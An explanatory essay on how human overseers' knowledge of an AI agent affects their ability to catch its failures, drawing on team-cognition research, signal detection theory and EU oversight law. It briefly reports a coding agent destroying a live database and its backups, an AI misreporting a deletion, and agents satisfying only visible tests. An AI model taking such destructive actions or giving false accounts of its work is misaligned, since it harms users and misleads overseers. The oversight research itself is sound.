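# Do human overseers need accurate mental models of AI agents to catch failures?

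## What an overseer can know about an AI, and how it could help catch a failure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Its examples come from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting failures. Every overseer has some mental model of the system, which is a picture of what it can do, where it tends to fail and how it gets to its answers. An overseer can know several different kinds of things about an AI, and they do not all help in the same way, although one would expect a more accurate mental model to improve supervision.

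A case reported by Fortune (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who founded the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was working on a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little step-by-step instruction. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explained that he planned to move the site to Amazon's cloud in stages. He managed his cloud setup with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy whole systems of networks, servers and databases. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform, but Grigorev decided that two separate setups were not worth the hassle or the cost. Then, because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated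 the live platform as a set of duplicates to clean up. It ran Terraform's destroy command, which took down the platform, its database of course records and the recovery snapshots. Grigorev later recovered the database.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, mentions that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and attributes the deletion to "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". So he knew what a correct Terraform operation looks like, but he seems to have lacked a correct view of what the agent was treating as disposable. Better knowledge of the agent might have saved the database. An engineer who knew nothing about AI but read every list of resources before deleting them might have saved it too. A single incident is not enough evidence to determine whether he needed a better understanding of the agent or only a more careful check.

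### Three kinds of knowledge, and trust

The usual definition of a mental model comes from *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985), in which Rouse and Morris compared how control engineers and cognitive scientists used the term. They defined it as whatever allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and why it is in its current state, and predict what it will do next. Some engineers had stretched the term to cover knowledge of the system, of the disturbances likely to act on it, and of the criteria and strategies of the task. Rouse and Morris warned that if a mental model is everything a person knows, research will only ever discover that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They conceded that their own definition did not fully avoid this problem.

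The warning applies to AI oversight, where "understanding the system" can mean many things. It helps to distinguish three kinds of knowledge. A competence model is the overseer's beliefs about when the AI succeeds and when it fails. A process model is the overseer's beliefs about how the AI reaches its outputs or chooses its actions. Task knowledge is the overseer's knowledge of what correct work looks like, whoever produced it, so strictly speaking it is not a model of the AI.

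One example that Gaube and colleagues use is an AI tool that analyzes head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a bleed. If the tool often misses very small bleeds, a radiologist's knowledge of that belongs to the competence model. If the tool uses only the image, not the patient's history, knowing that belongs to the process model. The ability to find a bleed on a scan that the tool left unmarked is task knowledge. A person can easily have some of these without the others. The tool's developer may know its error rates and workings in detail but be unable to read a scan, while a senior radiologist on the first day with the tool can read the scan but knows nothing about the tool.

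Any of the three can be wrong. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, note that a mental model reflects a person's perception of reality, so people's models vary in accuracy. A wrong model can still be useful. *On Looking into the Black Box* lists four studies that tried to infer people's models of a system from their behaviour, and in all four the inferred model differed systematically from the true one. A review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. Their theory of the calculator is false, but their sums come out right. An overseer might likewise recheck every figure in an AI's report because of a mistaken theory about how the AI does arithmetic, and catch real errors. An overseer's model should therefore be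 judged by its accuracy about the parts of a system that bear on failures, and most of the system's workings may not.

Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to rely on the system, and it can be high or low whatever the person knows. A newcomer may trust a tool completely, while an engineer who knows its error rates may be wary of it or may have stopped paying attention. Researchers can easily confuse trust with knowledge because they can't observe either one directly. According to the 2022 review, they have to infer both from people's behaviour or self-reports, and asking can change the answer, since a question about how trustworthy an AI is may make an operator more sceptical of it. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. It can result from too much trust, but also from lack of time or from not knowing what a correct output would look like.

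Overseers' confidence is also a poor measure of what they know. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. They found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### The steps of catching a failure

To catch a failure, an overseer has to decide what to examine, get evidence about it, recognise the error in that evidence, and act. The first three steps are enough to detect a failure, in the narrow sense of noticing that a particular output or action is wrong, but preventing harm also requires the fourth. The three kinds of knowledge are useful at different steps.

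Overseers can rarely look at everything, so it matters what they choose to examine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the material an agent generates while it works as massive and varied. Meanwhile, the user must approve actions, assess the accuracy of the agent's selections, evaluate the safety of its steps and foresee their consequences, all while trying to get work done. An overall accuracy figure gives little guidance on how much of that checking is necessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One system's errors could be easier to single out, though the figures alone do not establish the reason for the gap.

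A competence model helps most directly with this step, because with it the overseer can predict where errors are likely and can also judge which of the AI's own statements to doubt. Fortune (2025) quoted a user of the coding tool Replit whose AI had wrongly reported on the deletion of a database. He said that if he had known better that such reports can be false, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the claim and found that it was wrong. This is one person's hindsight, but it describes fairly exactly how a competence model can direct an overseer's attention to the right place, even though it doesn't stop the AI from failing.

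Once overseers have picked something to examine, they need evidence that would look different if the work were wrong. Such evidence is hardest to find for silent failures, which produce no error message, failed test or other visible warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and looked over what the agent had made, but their checks did not include the one that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied a great deal. Two kinds of knowledge could help. A process model may suggest what to test, because someone who knows that an agent tends to satisfy the tests it can see will write one it has not seen. Task knowledge tells the overseer which test would show whether the work is correct. Neither helps if the overseer cannot get the evidence, and Gaube and colleagues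 accordingly put the availability of information first among their conditions for successful monitoring, ahead of people's ability to detect and interpret it.

Recognising a failure depends mainly on knowledge of the task. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools that draft medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians can catch these errors without understanding how speech recognition works, because they know what was said in the consultation and what a sound note contains. The same paper reports that omissions are particularly hard to catch, since the reader has to notice what is missing. A competence model may help here, because a clinician who expects the software to leave things out will look for gaps.

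Older evidence from control engineering also suggests that practice at a task helps people monitor a machine that does it. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which one group trained by controlling a system by hand and another by watching an automatic controller. Both groups then monitored the automatic controller, and the manually trained group did clearly better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. The experimenters inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. The result does not show whether the advantage came from knowing the task or knowing the machine, since people learn about both by moving the stick.

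Acting is the step that depends least on knowledge. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the power to carry it out. Carrying it out takes authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is still available. A radiologist who spots a missed bleed can change the report, but a person who notices a destroy command after it has finished can only start on the recovery.

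### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

The share of failures an overseer catches can be a misleading measure of how well they detect failures, and signal detection theory explains why. Psychologists developed the theory for tasks in which a person must decide whether a faint signal is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection.

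Two things determine these results. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer raises a flag for a given amount of apparent evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, gives the standard formulas. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

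sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a more suspicious overseer.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer checks them all. The overseer flags half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, which gives 25 failures caught, about 48 false alarms, and a d′ of about 1.64. After a manager tells the overseer to be more careful, the overseer starts flagging anything slightly odd and catches 40 failures. If d′ has not changed, the false-alarm rate must have risen to about 21%, which means some 200 correct outputs are wrongly flagged. In that case the overseer flags outputs more readily but is no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. A person without any such ability could catch all 50 failures by flagging every output. If the overseer instead caught 40 failures while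 still flagging only 5% of the correct outputs, d′ would be about 2.49, a real gain in discrimination.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models play the overseer, notes that a single accuracy score cannot separate sharper discrimination from greater suspicion, although the two call for opposite changes in design. This matters for any claim that knowledge about an AI improves oversight. If a warning about an AI's weaknesses leads people to catch more of its errors, it may have taught them where the errors are, or it may only have made them more suspicious. Telling these apart requires checking how often people also flag correct outputs. Studies often plant only a few errors per person, so hit rates of exactly 0% or 100% are common, and the formula for d′ then gives infinity. Researchers usually add half a count to the hits and one to the number of errors, so that someone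 who caught four out of four scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The estimate is still rough with so few errors.

More suspicion is not always a mistake, of course. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the formula that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives, the overseer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

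β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With 5% of outputs wrong and equal stakes on both sides, β* is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so the overseer should demand strong evidence before flagging an output as wrong. If the stakes for wrong outputs are 19 times larger, β* falls to 1. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same rule. The rule requires an estimate of how often the signal occurs, and for an overseer that estimate is part of the competence model.

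All of this assumes that someone can say which outputs are wrong, since hits and misses can't be counted otherwise. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs and point out that one must first choose a standard of fairness.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI again produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, but the overseer has time to review only 200 and recognises 80% of the errors in them. The overseer has no idea where the errors are, so picks the 200 at random. These contain 10 errors on average, of which the overseer catches 8.

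Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 errors are in one identifiable group of 200 outputs, such as the scans from one machine. An overseer who knows this and reviews that group catches 32 errors. If the overseer wrongly believes the errors are concentrated in a different group of 200 and reviews that one, they catch only about 2, because the other 800 outputs contain 10 errors in total and a group of 200 holds about 2.5 of them. The last column below repeats the calculation for an overseer who recognises only 20% of the errors reviewed.

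| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Caught at 80% recognition | Caught at 20% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The group with 40 errors | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| A different group of 200 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In general, divide the outputs into groups. For each group g, let N be the number of outputs, e the error rate and s the share that the overseer reviews. With r as the chance that the overseer recognises an error on reviewing it,

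expected failures caught = r × Σ (N_g × e_g × s_g)

where the sum runs over all the groups and the total reviewed, Σ (N_g × s_g), cannot exceed the overseer's capacity. If some kinds of error are easier to recognise than others, r takes a different value in each group and moves inside the sum.

The competence model determines the shares s, and task knowledge mostly determines r. Because s and r are multiplied, a high value of one can't make up for a near-zero value of the other. An overseer who knows exactly where the errors are but recognises only a fifth of them catches 8 errors, the same as one who recognises four fifths but reviews at random. A process model has no term of its own in the formula. It can help only indirectly, by helping the overseer predict which group will hold the errors or by suggesting a check that raises r.

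An overseer with a false competence model catches 2 failures, while random review catches 8. Acting on an uncertain belief can still be worthwhile. If a belief about which group has the most failures is right with probability p, acting on it catches 32p + 2(1 − p) failures on average, which beats random review whenever p exceeds one in five. A blind guess among five groups of 200 would be right one time in five, so under these numbers any real information helps on average. But an overseer who is wrong may never find out, because the missed errors are in outputs that nobody opened. Spending half of the reviews on the suspect group and half at random on the rest would catch about 17 failures if the belief is right. If it is wrong, this split would catch about 6 and turn up some evidence of the mistake.

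The example also depends on errors being concentrated in certain groups. If every group had the same 5% error rate, the overseer would catch 8 errors whichever groups they reviewed, and even a perfectly accurate competence model wouldn't help them choose what to review. How much such a model can help depends on the shape of what researchers call the error boundary, the line between the inputs an AI handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

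When errors do cluster, an overseer can also use the competence model to set the threshold for flagging an output. The group with 40 errors has 4 correct outputs for every wrong one, while the remaining 800 outputs have 79 for every wrong one. If the stakes are equal, the overseer should therefore flag an output in the first group on much weaker evidence than in the rest.

### What EU law expects of overseers

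The European Union has written something like a competence model into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

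The capacities and limitations listed in Article 14 are close to what a competence model contains. The provision on interpreting output mentions the available interpretation tools, which might support part of a process model, but the article does not require overseers to know how the system reaches its results. The list largely omits task knowledge. The article comes closest to it in a rule for remote biometric identification, which, with some exceptions, requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The main duty concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system, and the article sets no test of whether a given overseer has formed an accurate picture of the system or catches more failures as a result.

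These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

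## What studies of human teams found

The EU's rules rest on the idea that people supervise a system better when they understand it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in human teams since the 1990s. They measure what team members know about their task and one another, and compare that with how well the team performs. Teams whose members hold similar and accurate mental models tend to do better. But psychologists have mostly studied how well people work together, and much less often whether they catch one another's mistakes.

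### Shared mental models

The psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the idea of shared mental models in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate with very little talking. They argued that members of such a team have overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment, their roles and one another, so each can predict what the others will do and need. According to Lim and Klein, this shared knowledge should matter most under time pressure, because soldiers who walk into an ambush, for example, can't stop to discuss a plan.

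In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse described four mental models that members of an effective team share. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for someone who oversees an AI.

| Model | What team members know | Nearest equivalent in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology and tools they work with | How the AI and its tools work |
| Task | Procedures, strategies, likely complications and conditions | Task knowledge |
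| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and ways of interacting | Who approves what, and when the AI should ask |
| Team members | One another's knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses | The competence model |

An AI agent could belong in more than one row. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people who work with autonomous systems, uses the same four models. It puts a team's material assets under equipment and its members' abilities and weaknesses under team members. An agent could go under equipment because the team owns and operates it, or under team members because it plans its own actions and has strengths and weaknesses that people need to learn.

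Most later studies merged the four models into a taskwork model, which covers the equipment and the task, and a teamwork model, which covers interaction and the team members. This makes the research harder to apply to oversight, because the teamwork score combines knowledge of a teammate's weaknesses with knowledge of who makes the decisions.

Team members' mental models can also be similar without being accurate. If everyone on a team has the same wrong idea about which target matters most, they may work together smoothly to take the wrong one. Researchers therefore score similarity (how much members agree with each other) separately from accuracy (how much they agree with the facts or with experts).

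### How researchers measure a mental model

The usual method is to give people a list of statements and ask how closely related each pair is. Lim and Klein gave soldiers 14 statements about taskwork, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation" and "The team is highly effective". Each soldier rated all 91 pairs from 1 to 7, then did the same for 14 statements about teamwork.

A program called Pathfinder turns these ratings into a network. Each statement is a point, and the more closely a person thinks two statements are related, the shorter the distance between them. The program keeps a direct link between two points only if no indirect route is shorter. For example, if the distance is 1 from A to B, 3 from B to C, and 5 from A to C, the program drops the direct link between A and C because the route through B has a length of 4. The remaining links form a rough map of the connections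 the person considers most direct.

To compare two people's networks, let X be the number of links they have in common and T the total number of links in both. Then

similarity = X ÷ (T − X)

If one network has four links and the other has only three of those four, their similarity is 3 ÷ (7 − 3), or 0.75. A team's similarity score is the average across all pairs of members. To score accuracy, researchers compare each member's network with one built from experts' ratings and average the results.

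Lim and Klein's experts were three army captains with at least five years of service. The captains' taskwork networks had an average similarity of .71, compared with .20 among the soldiers, who had been in their teams for ten weeks.

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with experts about how ideas fit together, which is not the same as knowing where a particular teammate will go wrong. One of Lim and Klein's teamwork statements was "Team members are aware of other team members' abilities", but the soldiers only rated how that statement related to others, on topics such as trust and communication. Nobody asked them what their teammates were good or bad at. The score therefore doesn't measure anything like a competence model, and a soldier could score high on accuracy without knowing that a teammate is a poor shot.

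### Seventy-one combat teams

Lim and Klein's study is one of the few that measured both properties in real teams. The Singapore Armed Forces had randomly assigned new conscripts to 71 teams of seven or eight soldiers. Three weeks after the survey, each team spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, including laying an ambush, securing a bridge or similar structure, and carrying injured comrades to a helicopter landing point. Assessors rated how efficiently and how well the team did each task.

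| Measure | Correlation with performance | Weight with similarity and accuracy entered together |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork similarity | .29 | .32 |
| Taskwork accuracy | .42 | .19 |
| Teamwork similarity | .21 | .18 |
| Teamwork accuracy | .23 | .21 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. On its own, taskwork accuracy therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance, and taskwork similarity for about 8%.

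In the first column, accurate knowledge of the task appears to matter most. The second column comes from regressions in which Lim and Klein entered similarity and accuracy together and allowed for differences between the three battalions. In those regressions, taskwork similarity has the larger weight. Similarity and accuracy are hard to separate because they correlate at .57, and team members who all agree with the experts must also agree with each other. The study supports the view that both are associated with better performance, but it can't show which matters more.

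Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the shared model was accurate. They found no such interaction for taskwork or teamwork, but pointed out that interactions are hard to detect. With only 71 teams, they could easily have missed a modest one.

Lim and Klein review earlier studies of accuracy, which had disagreed. Marks and colleagues (2000) found that teams with more accurate models performed better, but Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. Mathieu and colleagues (2005) also found no significant relationship between performance and the quality of models alone, although teams did best when their members shared high-quality models of teamwork. Lim and Klein looked for this kind of interaction and didn't find it. In the same year as the Singapore study, Edwards, Day, Arthur and Bell (2006) studied pairs of people learning a complex task and found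 that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did.

In an earlier experiment, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulator. Pairs with more similar models of the task and of the team worked together better and performed better. But similarity was linked to performance only through teamwork, meaning how well the pair coordinated, cooperated and communicated. Lim and Klein did find a direct link, and they thought the time pressure on combat teams might explain the difference.

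If similarity works mainly through coordination, it should be more useful to an overseer who trades tasks with an agent as they work than to one who reviews a finished report, because the reviewer has much less to coordinate.

### What the studies add up to

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, a broad term for how knowledge is organised and spread within a team, and estimated its correlation with performance at .38. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) considered only how similar team members' mental models were and, across 23 studies, estimated a correlation of .33.

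In that second analysis, the correlation between similarity and team process (activities such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up) depended on how researchers measured similarity. It was .31 when they used Pathfinder and −.05, close to zero, when they used questionnaires with rating scales. Similarity predicted performance under every method, but DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods because some estimates rest on only one or two studies.

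The largest of these analyses, *Conditioning team cognition* by Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), covers 107 studies and 7,778 teams. It found a correlation of .35 after correction for measurement error, which is about 12% of the variation in performance. They estimate that the true correlation lies between .16 and .54 in 80% of settings. An earlier update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, also found .35, but it used almost the same data, so the two results don't confirm each other. There is also some doubt about the number of teams, because the update reports 4,943 teams in its whole database but 7,775 in its analysis of performance alone.

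The update helps show how much team cognition adds to other explanations of team performance. How well members stuck together and carried out teamwork explained 12% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 17%.

None of these figures measures how much an accurate mental model helps. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that only compared members' models with experts'. The broader analyses combine accuracy with similarity and with transactive memory, a division of knowledge in which each member knows who knows what. Transactive memory is arguably the closest of the three to a competence model, since it involves knowing whom to rely on for which question. In the 2010 data, transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance (.44) than shared or accurate models did (.32). In the update, which had nearly twice as many studies, the order was reversed,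 with .29 for transactive memory and .39 for shared or accurate models. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams may have changed, but because the ranking reversed as studies were added, it is weak evidence that either kind of knowledge is more strongly related to performance.

### Teams with a clear leader, and teams that work apart

Niler and colleagues mainly studied when team cognition matters more. Their estimates ranged from .22 in teams whose members worked at different times to .42 in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender or age. They proposed that shared knowledge matters most when a team has little else to help it coordinate its work.

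One condition they examined was authority, which is relevant because an overseer has authority over the AI. They classed teams as low in authority differentiation if the members largely managed themselves, and as high if there was a clear formal leader. They expected teams with a leader to need less shared knowledge, since everyone knows who will settle a disagreement. As expected, the correlation was higher in self-managing teams (.35) than in teams with a clear leader (.28).

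The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. Niler and colleagues count two estimates as different if either lies outside the other's confidence interval. The .28 estimate lies just outside the interval around .35 (.30 to .39). But only 13 studies had teams with a clear leader, so the interval around .28 is wide (.16 to .40) and includes .35. When Niler and colleagues controlled for how each study had defined and measured team cognition, authority explained nothing more.

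They then split the studies by type of measure. Among studies that asked members to rate their beliefs on scales, the correlation was .50 in self-managing teams and .35 in teams with a leader. Among studies that mapped the structure of people's knowledge, as Pathfinder does, the figures were nearly the same, at .22 and .26. The team counts are puzzling, though, because the main comparison lists 664 teams with a clear leader and the split lists more than 4,000. These results are not a good reason to think that an overseer's authority makes knowledge of the AI less important. A leader with the authority to stop the team still has to notice that something is wrong.

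Overseers often read a record after an AI agent has acted, so teams whose members work at different times may be a closer match for oversight. The correlation was .22 in teams that worked mostly at different times and .36 in teams that worked at the same time, and this difference remained after statistical controls. Niler and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One possible explanation they offer is that teams working at different times depend on tools that record people's thinking. For instance, hospital staff on different shifts hand over their work with patient records and whiteboards, which may partly replace shared knowledge. A good agent log might likewise partly make up for an overseer's poor understanding of the agent. But this is only a plausible guess, because only six studies looked at teams that worked at different times, and those teams also tended to be spread over different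 places.

### Watching a teammate for mistakes

Salas, Sims and Burke listed mutual performance monitoring as one of five core parts of teamwork in *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (2005). This means keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own, to notice slips and lapses. In their account, monitoring improves results because it prompts someone to step in and help. It also relies on a shared mental model, since people who don't know what a teammate should be doing can't easily spot the teammate's mistakes.

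*Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance* (Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 31 pairs, each with an anaesthesia resident and an anaesthesia nurse. The researchers filmed each pair putting a simulated patient under general anaesthesia. Two psychologists coded how much the pair monitored each other and how much they monitored the systems, and two expert anaesthetists rated performance with a checklist. The researchers measured mental models by having participants arrange concepts into a map.

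Pairs who monitored each other more performed worse. Schmutz and Manser's review of 28 studies of hospital teams, *Do team processes really have an effect on clinical performance?*, gives the correlation between monitoring a teammate and performance as −.44. Burtscher and colleagues found that this relationship depended on how similar the two people's mental models were, and that more monitoring went with worse performance when the models were not similar. The models' similarity and accuracy also interacted in predicting performance, which they did not do in the Singapore teams.

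The result on monitoring has at least two possible explanations. Watching a colleague takes attention away from one's own work, and if the two have different ideas of the procedure, the watcher may not be able to tell an error from a reasonable variation. Monitoring would then distract the watcher with little benefit. Alternatively, pairs may start to watch each other closely because the procedure is already going badly, and pairs with different models may get into trouble more often. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it observed 31 pairs without changing how much they monitored. It also didn't plant errors and count how many the partner caught.

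Speaking up looks more helpful than watching. *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions* (Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues, 2012) found that teams whose members more often questioned, corrected or clarified what was being done performed better. This study used some of the same raw data as the monitoring study, so it isn't fully separate evidence. Perhaps watching helps only when it leads someone to say something. A person who speaks up also finds out whether the colleague made a mistake or had a good reason.

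Whether people catch failures depends on more than their knowledge. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone, and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only a team evaluation, while the rest expected individual feedback. Those who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the team did no better than one person.

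The loss of effort, which psychologists call social loafing, disappeared when people expected individual feedback. Each partner then monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the team benefited from having two people. Changing whether people shared the job and what feedback they expected was enough to change how many failures they found. An organisation that assigns two overseers to an AI, as EU law requires for some biometric identification, may therefore gain little from the second unless each knows that somebody will look at their individual performance.

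### From teammates to overseers

The analogy between teams and oversight is weakest in the outcome measured. Most team studies measure performance, and a team can perform well because its members make few mistakes, even if they rarely catch any. Of the 50 performance measures in Schmutz and Manser's review, 14 counted deviations during treatment, such as errors and unplanned events. These counts can be low because nothing went wrong or because somebody stepped in early, so they don't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The 2018 automation experiments come much closer to measuring detection than the studies of shared mental models do.

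Most of the evidence is also correlational. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task, found that teams with higher average cognitive ability had more accurate and more similar mental models. Able people may learn the task faster and also perform it better, so ability may explain some of the link between mental models and performance. Niler and colleagues also raise the possibility that performing well leads teams to develop better shared knowledge.

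Randomised trials can deal with both problems. In the pilot trial *Impact of a semi-structured briefing on the management of adverse events*, some anaesthesia teams had a briefing meant to align their mental models before a simulated airway emergency. The briefed teams moved faster through the stages that the briefing had explicitly covered. But they did not differ significantly from the other teams in how long they spent on the most drastic decision, whether to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck. This is some evidence that a briefing can change what people do, at least in the situations it covers. But the trial measured how quickly teams responded to an obvious emergency, not whether anyone noticed a hidden error.

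Similarity itself can work against error detection. Suppose two people review an AI's work, and each misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, only 16% of errors get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, more get through. With m as the share that each person misses and φ as the correlation between their misses,

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is .5, the share missed by both rises to 28%. At a correlation of 1 it is 40%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two people who learned a job from the same manual may coordinate well and still overlook the same gap in it.

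The same can happen between an overseer and an AI. If a programmer and a coding agent both assume that a set of times is in London time when it is in New York time, the agent's code will look right to the programmer because they share the same mistaken model of the task. An overseer who knows that the agent tends to make such assumptions has a mental model that is less similar to the agent's but more accurate about the agent. Accuracy is usually more useful than similarity for catching failures. Team researchers rarely separate the two, because their similarity scores count any disagreement between members as a shortfall.

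An overseer and an AI need to agree on what the task is, or the overseer will flag work that is correct under the instructions the AI received. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, which applies the team literature to medical AI, says that teams in general may well make errors in complex, coordinated work if their members fail to share mental models, but that complete overlap may be neither necessary nor optimal.

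A more basic difficulty in research on shared mental models with AI teammates is measuring them. The 2022 review of shared mental models in human-AI teams concluded that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures were holding the field back. A language model could fill in all 91 of Lim and Klein's ratings, but its answers wouldn't necessarily match whatever determines its actions. Studies of oversight can use a simpler method that doesn't require access to the AI's mental model. Researchers can ask people to predict where the AI will fail, or teach them where it does, and then see how many of its errors they catch.

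## Knowing where an AI fails

To predict an AI's failures, an overseer needs some idea of which inputs it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, reports an early test of how people form that idea and how much it helps them. (The 2026 study of language models as overseers is a different paper with the same short title.) Bansal and colleagues gave people a fallible AI in a simple game, let them learn from feedback where it failed, and measured how much money they earned.

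### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary formally. Let x be an input and h(x) the AI's output for that input. The error boundary is a function

f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

that is true when the output is correct and false when it is wrong. It differs from the AI's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. In the earlier example of a tool that reads head scans, the decision boundary runs between "bleed" and "no bleed", while the error boundary runs between the scans that the tool reads correctly and those it misreads.

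The overseer's competence model is a second function,

m(x′) → {trust, distrust}

where x′ stands for the features of the input that the overseer can see. These may not be the features the AI uses. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, which the records don't mention, while the AI may have test results that the doctor hasn't read. A more refined competence model would give a probability instead of a plain yes or no.

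Where the two functions disagree, the overseer either misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

### The assembly-line game

In the game, players had to decide whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defects at random and did not intend players to learn it. The only way to earn much was to work out when Marvin was wrong. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

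Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing "compute" earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 80%. At 50%, accepting loses an average of 6 cents.

With practice, players' earnings moved closer to those of a hypothetical player who knew the error boundary perfectly. However, Bansal and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably removed some slow learners too.

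One player was slow to learn where Marvin failed. Objects differed visibly in size, colour and shape, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money on several. The player eventually learned to override those too, then slipped and accepted the advice on another small red circle. After that, the player overrode Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour. Most of the mistakes came before about round 45.

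This player's competence model was too narrow for most of the game. A player could also make the model too broad, for instance by distrusting Marvin on every small object. Under these payoffs, a model that is too narrow costs more, because accepting a wrong recommendation loses 16 cents, while overriding a correct one gives up only 4.

### What makes a boundary hard to learn

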